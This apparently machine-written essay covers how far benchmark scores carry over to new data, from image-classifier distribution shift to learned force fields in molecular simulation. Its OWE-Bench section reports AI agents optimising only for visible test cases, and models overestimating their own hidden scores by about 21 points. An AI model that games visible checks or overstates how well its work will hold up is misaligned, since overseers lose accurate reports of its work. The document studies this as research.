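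Individual contestants do sometimes overfit. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on Higgs boson data that close to 2,000 people entered. The team that led the public ranking had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots the contests with the largest average gaps between public and private scores. *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark that enters AI agents in past Kaggle contests, compares the agents with the private rankings because contestants sometimes overfit to the public ones.

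A leader's fall on new data does not prove overfitting, though. *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a benchmark for search engines, compared a public set of 5,793 queries with a private set of 45. By two common metrics, the system that ranked first on the public queries would rank third or fourth on average on the private ones. A leader usually owes part of its lead to luck, and 45 queries are few enough to change the order of systems of similar quality, so the leader could well lose first place even without overfitting.

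### Accuracy on the line

The new ImageNet images differ only slightly from the old ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked whether the pattern also holds for larger shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each on held-out data from the training distribution and on data from an unseen distribution. Their plots show each model as a point, with accuracy on the familiar data on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the new data on the vertical axis, both on the probit scale.

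On most of the data sets, the points lie close to a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for, so an R² of 1 means the old score predicts the new one perfectly.

| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, another image collection (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
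| CIFAR-10 | Same images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Rendered household objects | Changed lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region only | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

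The lines usually run well below the diagonal where both accuracies would be equal, so models lose accuracy on the new data, but by a predictable amount. Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more of the same data moved it along the line but not off it. The bounds from learning theory can guarantee that two scores will be close if the distributions are close, but they don't predict that a large drop will follow a rule.

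If models' scores on new data rise in a straight line with their scores on old data, the model that scores best on the old data is also the best choice for the new data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports a consistent result. It compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, each drawn from several sources, and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best results from methods designed for unseen sources.

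Even when R² is high, the line's errors can exceed the differences between the leading models. Suppose the models' new scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale. With an R² of 0.995, the line's typical error is 0.035, or about 1.2 percentage points for a model near 70% accuracy. With an R² of 0.88, it is about 6 points. Two leading models may differ by less than a point. Including very weak models widens the spread of scores, which makes a high R² easier to reach.

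### Why a line can arise

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of the pattern. It has two classes with centres on opposite sides of zero, and the cases of each class scatter around its centre equally in every direction. A linear classifier measures each case along one direction and splits the cases at zero. The probit of the classifier's accuracy is the distance from zero to a centre along that direction, divided by the spread of the cases.

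Now let the shift multiply the distance by α and the spread by γ, and also push the centres in a random direction. Then

probit(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(old accuracy) + remainder

The remainder depends on how far the random push goes along the classifier's direction. Two unrelated directions in a d-dimensional space are almost perpendicular when d is large, so the remainder shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to about 87.5% and one with 80% falls to about 72%, regardless of how each was trained.

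The result requires that the shift move the data in a way unrelated to what the classifiers rely on, and that the cases scatter in the same pattern before and after it. The exceptions below violate one or both conditions.

### Exceptions

Plain Gaussian noise breaks the second condition. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so real images vary much more in some directions than in others, but the noise varies equally in all of them. When Miller and colleagues added such noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. When they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

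The most worrying exception is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer that has spread. The new images come from a hospital not in the training data and differ mainly in how the hospital stained and photographed the tissue. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new one. The variation remained after Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, so the random seed does not explain all of it. Strong data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images, reduced the variation but did not remove it.

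Training networks to have matching internal features across hospitals may not solve this. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, found that on Camelyon17 this training made the features less useful at unseen hospitals.

Training a model on other data can also move it off the line that relates most models' scores on old data to their scores on new data. Miller and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet stayed on this line for satellite images but followed a different one for wildlife photos. Scores on old data can therefore mislead someone comparing models with different training histories, as in almost any comparison of commercial models.

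### When a better familiar score predicts a worse new one

Models that score higher on old data can even score lower on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to the right label. They also mislabeled a large share of the training images, using a noise probability of 0.5.

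| Training | Relation between familiar and new accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct labels, fitted perfectly | Positive |
| Noisy labels, fitted perfectly | Negative |
| Noisy labels, not fitted perfectly | Positive, but weaker |

To fit a wrong label, a network has to use something that distinguishes that image from similar ones, often nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the task. Each gets a small weight and does little harm on familiar data, but a shift in the data can change many of them at once. Suppose a linear model gives a weight of 0.1 to each of 100 nuisance features, and a shift moves each feature by 0.5 in the harmful direction. The model's output then changes by 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5, enough to reverse a decision made with a margin of 2. With only 20 such features, the output would change by 1 and the decision would stand.

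In a simulation with a linear model, accuracy on familiar data rose as the training set grew, but accuracy on the shifted data fell when some labels were wrong, because a larger training set contains more wrong labels to fit.

Sanyal and colleagues' proof assumes that the shift runs against the model's weights on average, and a noise probability of 0.5 is extreme. Stopping training early was enough to keep the relation positive. The reversal is therefore probably rare among carefully trained models, but it shows that the positive relation depends on how people train their models and that a new training practice could end it.

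### Benchmarks that cannot show the failure

A strong correlation can also mean that the new data are too similar to the old data to expose a shortcut. Suppose the real signal in some images gives the right answer 75% of the time, while their colour gives it 90% of the time in the training distribution. A model that follows colour in a share s of cases and the real signal in the rest has an accuracy of

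75% + s × (accuracy of colour − 75%)

| Share of cases decided by colour | Familiar data, colour right 90% of the time | New data, colour right 80% of the time | New data, colour right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half | 82.5% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| All | 90% | 80% | 10% |

If colour is right 80% of the time in the new data, the models rank in the same order as on the old data, and the one that relies entirely on colour scores highest. If colour is right only 10% of the time, the order reverses. The correlation between old and new scores stays positive as long as colour is still right more often than the real signal.

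*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes this problem with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with misleading colours. Ordinary training fails badly on a version where the link between colour and digit is reversed if no other version reverses it. Adding a second reversed version brings the worst result much closer to the typical one. Whether a benchmark reveals the weakness therefore depends on which versions it includes.

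When R² is high and accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data almost perfectly, the new data add little information about the models. A tester looking for reliance on shortcuts needs data on which the shortcut fails. A benchmark with a strong correlation is still useful if its new data resemble the conditions of use, as images from later years might, because the correlation then suggests that accuracy on familiar data will also predict accuracy in use.

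### New questions for language models

Language models' training data come largely from the web and may include the test, a problem called contamination. The small models that Hasan and colleagues trained on test questions are an extreme case. To avoid this, testers can write new questions or use questions about events after the training data end, but a model that can search the web may still find the answers.

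*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 150 prediction-market questions whose outcomes were already known. A model forecast the answers using a web search with a cutoff date before each outcome. When the search returned copies of pages saved before the cutoff, the model did about as well as the market price at the time. When the search filtered pages only by publication date, the model beat the market by 0.052 on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A page can keep its old publication date after someone adds newer information, so the model's advantage probably came from leaked answers.

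Faulty automatic checks can also reward memorisation. Suppose that in 10 of 100 programming problems, the check rejects every correct solution except the original author's. A model that solves all 100 problems in its own way scores 90%, while a model that has memorised the author's solutions scores 100%. Near the top of such a benchmark, a higher score may reflect memorisation rather than skill. Newly written problems prevent the memorisation but can have the same faulty checks, so evaluators have to inspect the checks as well as the date the problems were written.

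### OWE-Bench

Cole and colleagues built OWE-Bench to measure how far results on visible cases carry over to hidden ones. They work at Mercor, which recruited the experts who wrote the tasks. The 26 tasks come from software, physical engineering, machine learning and scientific computing, and include designing cheaper concrete buildings, rebuilding machine parts from drawings and training a small language model to solve chess puzzles. An AI agent has between 4 and 18 hours to develop a solution on the visible cases, and a separate program scores it on the hidden cases.

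Each task has its own measure of quality, so Cole and colleagues put them on a common scale:

score = (result − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The baseline is usually the starting solution's result, and the ceiling is an estimate of the best attainable result. Scores are clipped to the range 0 to 1. Fourteen models made eight attempts at each task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 54.6%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 44.2%.

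On 21 tasks, Cole and colleagues could use the same formula to score solutions on the provided cases and the hidden ones. The solutions scored 17.6 points higher on the provided cases (95% confidence interval 16.0 to 19.3). The three strongest models would have averaged 64 on the provided cases but scored 48 on the hidden ones.

The order of the models changed much less. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.96, where 1 means the rankings are identical. The main exception was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which ranked fifth on the provided cases and eighth on the hidden ones, with a 35-point difference between its scores. On two tasks that involve rebuilding machine parts, it ranked first on the provided parts but seventh and eighth on the hidden ones.

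The average of 17.6 points combines three kinds of task:

| Provided cases | Tasks | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way as the hidden cases | 9 | 10.6 points |
| Supplied with their answers | 4 | 20.9 |
| Different from the hidden cases by design | 8 | 23.8 |

The familiar score was close to the hidden score on many tasks, but it was far too high on a few, which raise these averages considerably. Two of the tasks that differ by design require solutions that work on new machines or in new regions, and have gaps of 67 and 70 points. Without them, the overall average is about 12. Among the nine tasks with similar cases, the gap is 54 points for shortening a record of database changes and 25 for speeding up a small programming language, while the other seven average only about 2. The median gap over all 21 tasks is 10.3 points.

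The database and programming tasks show how a gap between scores on the provided and hidden cases can arise even when nobody intended a shift in the data. GPT-6.1 Sol sped up the individual practice programs instead of the core of the language, and judged its progress only on those programs. Claude Opus 5.5 did not test its database solution on larger, unfamiliar workloads. Across the eight software tasks, 134 of 896 attempts passed every check on the provided cases but scored zero on the hidden ones.

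### What the agents expected

Cole and colleagues also asked each model to read the log of its own attempt and forecast the hidden score. All 14 models forecast too high a score, by 21 points on average. The models' 80% confidence ranges contained the true score only 55% of the time. The forecasts put the hidden score 5.5 points below the score on the provided cases, about a third of the actual gap. Because the models worked from the log after the attempt, forecasts made at the moment of submission might have been different.

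The models' judgement of which attempt was better was more useful. Choosing the attempt, out of eight, that scored highest on the provided cases raised the average hidden score from 25.8 to 32.2. A perfect choice would have raised it to 38.0. Choosing by the models' own forecasts achieved somewhat less of the possible gain.

More checking on the same cases did not noticeably raise scores. In a follow-up on two tasks, agents had another hour to improve a finished solution. Half were told to test each change against the existing version and to keep the original if nothing was better. These agents resubmitted the original in 18% of runs, compared with 3% for the others, but the two groups had nearly the same average score.

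### How far to trust the 18 points

A gap between provided and hidden cases does not prove overfitting, because the hidden cases may simply be harder. Cole and colleagues propose a control for tasks that have a fixed reference solution:

excess gap = agents' gap − reference solution's gap

If the hidden cases are harder for everyone, the reference solution should lose points on them too, and subtracting its loss from the models' loss corrects for that difficulty. In the concrete-building task, where the best-known designs served as the reference, the models lost 10.7 points more than the reference, with an interval from 1.9 to 18.7. About half of this excess was related to building size, which counts for more in the hidden set. This control covers one task and six models, so the share of the overall gap that comes from harder cases remains unknown.

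The choice of tasks probably made the gap larger. Reviewers rejected a task in its current form if a leading agent's average score got two thirds of the way from the baseline to the ceiling. Suppose agents score 75 on the provided cases of two candidate tasks, but 70 on the hidden cases of the first and 50 on those of the second. Reviewers would reject the first task, which has a gap of 5 points, and keep the second, which has a gap of 25. About 400 candidate tasks passed the automated checks, and 26 entered the benchmark. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not describe typical engineering work, and the gap may not either.

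Mercor also has a commercial interest in the result. It recruits experts to write demanding tasks, so it gains if AI developers conclude that their models need more such tasks. This is no reason to dismiss the measurements, and Cole and colleagues have released the tasks and the records of the attempts so that others can check them. But researchers without that interest should repeat the comparison on tasks not selected for difficulty.

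### Keeping the order and keeping the level

In both the rebuilt image tests and OWE-Bench, the models largely kept their order on new data, but their scores changed. The order is mainly what someone needs to choose between models, and indices of general capability also depend on models keeping a similar order across tests. Deciding whether a model is good enough to use requires the scores themselves. If a hospital requires 90% accuracy, a model whose accuracy has fallen to 72% does not meet that requirement, even if it is still the best available.

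In OWE-Bench, the tasks with the largest gaps were usually also those on which the provided cases were least useful for choosing between attempts. On the task with new machines, every solution had a perfect score on the provided data, so that score could not be used to rank them.

When models' accuracies on old and new data follow a line, a tester can use it to estimate a model's accuracy on the new data. The random-features model scored 0.45 lower on the probit scale on the new CIFAR-10 images than on the old ones. Applying the same loss to a network with 93.0% accuracy on the old images predicts about 84.8% on the new ones, and Recht and colleagues measured 84.9%. The same calculation for the new hospital in Camelyon17 could be wrong by more than 40 percentage points. A tester can't distinguish these two situations using only scores on the old data, and needs labelled examples from the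 new distribution to find out whether a line exists.

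## Learned force fields tested by running simulations

Most tests in the last section measured the same property, usually accuracy, on different data. Learned force fields can be tested on held-out properties, because researchers fit them to one set of quantities and use them to calculate others.

A force field is a function that takes the positions and chemical elements of a group of atoms and returns their total energy and the force on each atom. Scientists use it to simulate how the atoms move, for example to find how fast lithium ions travel through a battery material. Accurate forces usually come from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum calculation that models the electrons. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so a system twice as large takes about eight times as long. According to *A practical guide to machine learning interatomic potentials* (Jacobs,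 Morgan and colleagues, 2025), DFT used about 40% of British academic supercomputing in one recent year, mostly to simulate moving atoms.

Older force fields avoid this computation by using simple formulas based on physical intuition. A learned force field instead uses a flexible function, often a neural network, fitted to the results of quantum calculations. Jacobs and colleagues put its typical error at a few to tens of millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, often a tenth of the older formulas' error.

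### Fitting energies and forces

The training data are snapshots of atoms, each with an energy and a set of forces from the reference calculation. Training reduces a loss of the form

loss = average over snapshots of [ a × (energy error)² + b × sum over atoms of |force error|² ]

Developers often make b much larger than a, because a simulation moves atoms according to the forces and doesn't use the energy directly. The usual test score is the average force error on held-out snapshots, in meV per ångström (Å, a tenth of a nanometre).

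The force on an atom is the downhill slope of the energy as the atom moves. Many learned force fields predict only the energy and calculate its slope to get the forces. Others predict the forces directly, which is faster, but those forces may not be the slope of any energy.

### What users want from a simulation

A simulation calculates the forces on the atoms, moves every atom forward by a tiny time step according to Newton's second law, and repeats. With steps of one femtosecond, simulating 500 picoseconds (ps), or half a billionth of a second, takes 500,000 steps. Users want averages over the whole run, known as observables, and rarely need the exact path of any atom.

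The radial distribution function (RDF) describes structure:

RDF(r) = atoms found in a thin shell at distance r from an atom / atoms expected there at the average density

An RDF of 2 at some distance means that atoms are twice as common there as on average. At very short distances the RDF is zero, because atoms can't overlap. Scientists can also measure the RDF in experiments.

Diffusivity describes how quickly particles spread out:

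D = average squared distance moved in time t / 6t, for large t

In water with a diffusivity of 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ m²/s, the average squared displacement of the molecules after 100 ps is 1.38 × 10⁻¹⁸ m², so a typical molecule has moved about 1.2 nanometres. Estimating diffusivity takes a long simulation, so it can't be done with a force field that breaks down after 20 ps.

A user therefore also needs stability, meaning that the simulation stays physically realistic for as long as the calculation requires. In *Forces are not Enough*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022) defined a liquid or solid simulation as unstable once

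∫ |reference RDF(r) − simulated RDF(r)| dr > Δ

where the simulated RDF is an average over one picosecond. They set Δ to 3.0 for water. For single molecules, the simulation fails when any bond is more than 0.5 Å longer or shorter than its normal length. Realistic simulations never cross these thresholds, and in the experiments no simulation that crossed them recovered.

### Low force errors and short simulations

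The benchmark, which Fu and colleagues revised in 2023, compared nine learned force fields. For the water test, they simulated 64 molecules for a nanosecond and saved 100,000 snapshots. They used 10,000 snapshots to train and validate each force field and measured its force error on 10,000 others. They then ran five 500 ps simulations with each force field. The table gives averages. Diffusivity errors are in units of 10⁻⁹ m²/s, and the reference diffusivity is 2.3 in the same units.

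| Force field | Force error (meV/Å) | Stable time (ps) | Oxygen–oxygen RDF error | Diffusivity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GemNet-T | 0.7 | 25 | 0.22 | – |
| GemNet-dT | 1.3 | 7 | 0.42 | – |
| DimeNet | 1.4 | 30 | 0.27 | – |
| NequIP | 1.5 | 500 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| PaiNN | 5.1 | 12 | 0.30 | – |
| DeepPot-SE | 5.8 | 247 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| SchNet | 9.5 | 232 | 0.63 | 1.90 |
| ForceNet | 10.9 | 7 | 0.79 | – |
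| SphereNet | 16.1 | 500 | 0.89 | 2.23 |

A dash means that no run lasted the 100 ps needed to estimate diffusivity. GemNet-T had the lowest force error, but its simulations broke down after an average of 25 ps. NequIP had twice that error and completed every run. DeepPot-SE had eight times GemNet-T's error, but its simulations lasted ten times as long and gave the most accurate diffusivity. The rank correlation between force error and stable time is about 0.3, so simulations with less accurate force fields tended to last slightly longer, though nine models are too few to distinguish this from no relation.

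Testing for stability is not enough either, because a simulation can be wrong throughout without collapsing. SphereNet completed every run, but its diffusivity error was almost as large as the diffusivity itself.

DeepPot-SE's lead over NequIP in diffusivity is less certain than it looks in the table. DeepPot-SE's runs varied greatly in length, and the diffusivity estimate used only those that lasted at least 100 ps. With a dataset of 90,000 snapshots, all its runs were stable, but its diffusivity error rose to 0.35, while NequIP's stayed at 0.18.

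More data of the same kind did not reliably help. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 90,000 snapshots cut GemNet-T's force error from 5.0 to 0.7, but its stable time rose only from 6 to 20 ps. DeepPot-SE's force error fell only from 6.7 to 5.9, yet its stable time rose from 108 to 500 ps. By force error alone, the extra data would appear to have helped GemNet-T far more.

The snapshots were only 10 femtoseconds apart, so a randomly chosen test snapshot usually had a very similar one in the training data. To check whether this explained the low force errors, Fu and colleagues trained on the first 10,000 snapshots of the run and tested on the last 10,000. GemNet-T's force error was still 0.7, and its simulations still collapsed, after 21 ps on average. The random test had therefore measured force errors accurately for this kind of snapshot, but those errors did not predict whether simulations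 would stay stable.

Several of the force fields performed worse on a larger system. In simulations of 512 water molecules after training on 64, NequIP remained stable for the full 150 ps, but its force error rose from 1.5 to 7.7 and its diffusivity error from 0.18 to 0.89. DeepPot-SE remained stable for only 19 ps, and Fu and colleagues suspect that its design can't pass information far enough between atoms.

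### How a small error becomes a collapse

An average force error can hide rare, very large errors. Suppose a force field gets one in every ten million forces badly wrong. The 10,000 test snapshots contain 1.9 million forces, so they would probably include no such error. Even if they did, a single error of 10,000 meV/Å would raise the average by only 0.005 meV/Å. A 500 ps simulation calculates 96 million forces, so it would include about ten of these errors.

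This count assumes that the errors are spread evenly, but in a simulation one error makes the next more likely, because each step starts from the positions that the previous forces produced. Every test snapshot comes from the reference simulation, in which correct forces push atoms apart when they get too close. A learned force that is slightly too weak can let two atoms move closer than in any training snapshot. At that distance the training data hardly constrain the model, so the next force may be further off and push the atoms even further outside the training distribution.

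In the collapses that Fu and colleagues examined, the simulation was stable for a long time before a few atoms moved into an impossible arrangement. The predicted forces then became extreme, and the disorder quickly spread through the whole system. Shorter time steps did not make GemNet-T's water simulations more stable, which suggests that the predicted forces caused the collapses, rather than the method of moving the atoms.

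Alanine dipeptide is a small molecule that switches between several shapes. It spends little time in some of them, so the training data contained few examples of those shapes, even though the data came from a long, well-equilibrated simulation. NequIP completed five of six runs, and the one that failed had started from one of these rare shapes.

If poor coverage is the cause, training on unusual arrangements should help more than training on additional ordinary ones. Fu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GemNet did become more stable with more data, and that data included deliberately distorted molecules.

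### A solid in which the scores agreed

Force error was a much better guide for LiPS, a solid that conducts lithium ions. Its atoms move more slowly than those of a liquid, and seven of the nine force fields completed almost all of the 50 ps runs. The table lists those seven. The reference diffusivity is 1.35, in the same units as before.

| Force field | Force error (meV/Å) | Diffusivity error |
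|---|---|---|
| GemNet-T | 1.3 | 0.24 |
| GemNet-dT | 1.4 | 0.28 |
| DimeNet | 3.2 | 0.30 |
| NequIP | 3.7 | 0.34 |
| SphereNet | 8.3 | 0.40 |
| PaiNN | 11.7 | 0.40 |
| SchNet | 28.8 | 0.38 |

The rank correlation between force error and diffusivity error is about 0.88. The two probably agree here because small errors have little chance to build up in a simulation that stays close to the training data. Force error is still a poor predictor of the size of the diffusivity error. SchNet's force error is 22 times GemNet-T's, but its diffusivity error is only 1.6 times as large. GemNet-T, the best of the seven models, still has a diffusivity error of 18%.

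GemNet-T is thus the best choice for this solid and a poor one for water, although it has the lowest force error on both. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the force errors alone.

### Conserving energy

Later work identified one reason force fields with similar errors behave so differently. If forces are the slope of an energy, moving the atoms along any path that returns to the start requires no net work. Forces that a model predicts directly may not have this property, so the atoms can gain a little energy on each cycle, and these gains can add up. An atom that vibrates once every 20 femtoseconds and gains 0.01 meV each time gains 50 meV in 100 picoseconds, about twice the typical thermal energy at room temperature.

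Calculating forces as the slope of the energy is not enough, because the energy must also vary smoothly. Some force fields use only a fixed number of each atom's nearest neighbours, so a tiny movement can replace one neighbour with another and make the energy jump. A simulation takes steps of finite length, so jumps and sharp bends in the energy cause errors that accumulate.

Fu, Wood and colleagues at Meta introduced a force field called eSEN in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* (2025). They trained versions of it that differed in one design choice at a time and tested whether each conserved energy in 100 ps simulations.

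| Version of eSEN | Force error on materials | Force error on molecules | Conserves energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.96 | 6.36 | Yes |
| Limited number of neighbours | 44.11 | 6.52 | No |
| No smoothing at the maximum distance | 44.69 | 6.33 | No |
| Forces predicted directly | 43.62 | 10.98 | No |

On materials, the force errors of the four versions are within 3% of one another, and the version that predicts forces directly has the lowest. A developer who chose by this error would therefore have picked a version that does not conserve energy.

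*From Evaluation to Design*, a 2026 paper, similarly compares two versions of another force field. The versions differ in how they select neighbours and have force errors of 3.01 and 3.02 meV/Å. In simulations, the energy of the first drifted by 19.1 meV per atom and that of the second by 0.68 meV per atom.

Smoothness also matters for properties that depend on the curvature of the energy, such as the vibrations of a crystal. To estimate the curvature, a program moves an atom slightly and divides the change in force by the distance moved. An error of 10 meV/Å in that change becomes a curvature error of 1,000 meV/Å² for a movement of 0.01 Å, but only 50 meV/Å² for a movement of 0.2 Å. The pendulum model with a small ripple likewise had accurate values but wrong slopes. Fu, Wood and colleagues tested eqV2-S-DeNS, a force field that predicts forces directly, and found that its error in the highest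 vibration frequency (expressed in kelvins) fell from 280 to 58 when they used the larger movement. For eSEN, which conserves energy, the error was 21 with the standard method.

### Whether the test error now predicts more

Fu, Wood and colleagues then compared test errors with the accuracy of calculated physical properties. The two were only weakly related across all force fields, but among the force fields that had passed the energy test, those with lower errors in predicted energies also tended to give more accurate vibrational properties and thermal conductivity. The researchers suggest that once a force field has passed the energy test, developers could use the test error, which takes little compute to measure, as a guide.

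Results from Matbench Discovery, a public benchmark of force fields for materials, show why the energy test is needed first. These three force fields were trained on all or part of the same dataset. The first score measures how well they identify stable materials, and the second measures their error in predicting thermal conductivity, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Force field | Stable materials (higher is better) | Thermal conductivity error |
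|---|---|---|
| eSEN | 0.831 | 0.340 |
| eqV2-S-DeNS | 0.815 | 1.676 |
| SevenNet-l3i5 | 0.760 | 0.550 |

By the first score, eqV2-S-DeNS is nearly as good as eSEN and clearly better than SevenNet. Its thermal conductivity error is three times SevenNet's.

This is real progress since 2022, but it does not show that force error now predicts simulation quality in general. The relation concerns errors in energy rather than force, and the evidence is plots of a modest number of models from a team that was also presenting its own force field. The properties tested depend mainly on small movements around stable structures, so the result may not hold for diffusion in liquids. Conserving energy also does not prevent a collapse. In the earlier benchmark, GemNet-T conserved energy when simulating the lithium conductor, but its water simulations failed. If the learned energy is far too low for some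 impossible arrangement, atoms can fall into that arrangement while the total energy stays constant.

Fifty researchers took a similar view in *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop in Lausanne in January 2026. They call a low error on a fixed test set "necessary but rarely sufficient", and add that a force field with a mediocre error can be adequate for a particular question if its errors cancel. A low average error can also hide mistakes at a defect or a reactive site, which may contain few of the atoms but determine the result.

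### The tests now in use

Many current force fields are general-purpose models that cover much of the periodic table, and users often apply them to materials without further training. These users can no longer assume that the developer tested anything similar to the simulation they plan to run. Public benchmarks now include tests of physical behaviour for this reason.

*MLIPAudit* (2025) runs each force field for 100 ps at 300 K on a varied set of large biological molecules. It looks for sudden jumps in temperature, which indicate that the simulation has exploded, and for hydrogen atoms that drift away. *MLIP Arena* (2025) adds four categories of test to the usual error measures, including tests of whether models respect physical laws and symmetries. These tests do not depend on a particular DFT reference, which makes it easier to compare force fields developed with different quantum methods.

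Behler and colleagues consider several checks essential alongside test errors, including stability at high temperature, structure, elasticity, diffusion, melting points and vibrational spectra. Their list covers most of what the 2022 benchmark measured, and much more. It is a recommendation, however, and benchmarks differ in which parts they include.

A stability test of 100 ps also can't rule out a failure that usually occurs after a nanosecond. If failures occur at a constant average rate of one per nanosecond, a force field has about a 90% chance of passing one such test and a 61% chance of passing all five if the test is run five times. A tester would need about 3 nanoseconds of simulation in total to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

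These benchmarks, too, become subject to adaptive reuse and contamination once they are widely used. Behler and colleagues warn that developers design for high scores once funding and publication depend on them, and that test structures tend to end up in later training sets. They recommend that benchmark maintainers and model developers be different people, and that every benchmark have a plan for retiring it.

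### Training for stability

Developers can also add the results of simulations to the training. Raja, Amin and colleagues (2024), in *Stability-Aware Training of Machine Learning Force Fields with Differentiable Boltzmann Estimators*, did this after ordinary training on energies and forces had finished. Their method works in cycles:

1. It runs many simulations in parallel until a set share of them become unstable.
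2. It rewinds the unstable ones to shortly before the failure.
3. It simulates that stretch again, compares an observable with its reference value, and adjusts the force field to reduce the difference. It repeats this step until few simulations fail.

For aspirin, the observable was the distribution of distances between atoms, which changes when a bond stretches too far. The reference distribution came from the existing data, so the method needed no new quantum calculations.

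The difficult part is working out how each parameter affects an average over a long simulation. Following the effect through thousands of steps is expensive and numerically unstable. Raja and colleagues instead use the fact that a system at temperature T visits an arrangement of energy U with a probability proportional to exp(−U/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. It follows that

change in the observable's average = −(1/kT) × covariance(observable, change in energy)

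for a small change in a parameter. Suppose 10% of the sampled arrangements have an overstretched bond, and a parameter change raises the energy of only those arrangements by a tenth of kT. The formula predicts that their share falls by 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9 percentage points, to 9.1%. The training can therefore make bad arrangements rarer without following any atom's path.

The table compares each force field before and after the extra training. The aspirin force field was a SchNet model, and the water force field was a GemNet-T model. Each was initially trained on 1,000 snapshots.

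| Measurement | Role in the extra training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin, median stable time | Controlled when training started and stopped | 42 ps | 602 ps |
| Aspirin, energy error | Remained in the loss | 0.87 kcal/mol | 1.4 kcal/mol |
| Water, runs stable for 1,000 ps | Controlled when training started and stopped | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Water, diffusivity (reference 2.3) | Held out | 1.3 | 2.4 |

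For aspirin, the new version was more stable than ordinary models trained on 50,000 snapshots, but its energy error was 61% higher than the earlier version's, and its force error was also higher. A developer who chose between the two versions by the usual test scores would have kept the earlier one, which lasted 42 ps.

Raja and colleagues describe the increase in error as minor and note that DFT itself can be wrong by up to 2.3 kcal/mol for such molecules. That comparison is only partly reassuring. Behler and colleagues point out that DFT errors tend to be systematic, so they often cancel when a user compares two energies. The errors of a learned force field may cancel less well.

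After this training, the distances between atoms in aspirin are a fitted quantity, so a good match at the training temperature is no longer independent evidence. Stability was not part of the loss, but it determined when training stopped, so it was at best partly held out. Raja and colleagues describe how a force field could pass both tests without making the molecule move realistically, by confining it to a few arrangements with exactly the right distances.

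A test for this has to measure motion. Raja and colleagues used the velocity autocorrelation function, which describes how quickly atoms lose their original speed and direction. Confining the molecule would make this function inaccurate, but after the extra training it was about as accurate as before. They also simulated aspirin at 350 K and 700 K, although the extra training had used only 500 K. At 350 K, about 80% of the original model's simulations had failed after a nanosecond, compared with almost none of the new model's.

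For water, the training observable was the average oxygen–hydrogen bond length. Diffusivity is a good held-out property because correct bond lengths do not ensure that molecules spread at the right speed. The hydrogen–oxygen RDF is less independent because it includes the bonded pairs whose distance the training had corrected.

Five runs are a small sample, and the result also depends on the starting model. The original GemNet-T model in this study had a median stable time of 312 ps, while GemNet-T averaged 6 ps in the 2022 benchmark with the same number of snapshots. Details of training or simulation must therefore strongly affect stability, so a single published figure may be a poor guide to how the same design will perform elsewhere.

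### The reference can be wrong

All these tests compare a learned force field with the calculation that supplied its training data. A scientist usually wants to know about the real material, and the two errors add:

prediction − experiment = (prediction − reference) + (reference − experiment)

Suppose the measured diffusivity is 2.3 and the reference method gives 3.0. A force field that reproduces the reference perfectly will be wrong by 0.7. One that gives 2.5 will be closer to the experiment, but only because its error in reproducing the reference happens to offset most of the reference's own error.

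Fu, Wu and colleagues generated the reference data for the water benchmark with a classical water model rather than quantum calculations. They used this model because it needed little compute, and other researchers had adjusted it to match measured properties of water, including its diffusivity. This was a reasonable way to compare nine force fields with a known answer. But a diffusivity close to 2.3 shows only that a force field copied the classical model well, not that a force field trained on DFT would get the diffusivity of real water right.

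Behler and colleagues call the accuracy limit set by the reference method the "quantum ceiling". An uncertainty of 5 meV per atom in the force field may mean little if the DFT reference is uncertain by 50 meV per atom. They report that for general-purpose models in demanding simulations, the model's error relative to the reference is already often smaller than the reference's error relative to experiment. Users would then gain little from a closer fit to the reference and more from better reference data.

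If a simulation gives a melting point that disagrees with experiment, the error may come from the force field, from the way the simulation moves the atoms, or from a run that was too short. But for many properties, such as reaction rates, getting a reference value from quantum calculations would take too much computing time, so an experiment may be the only check available.

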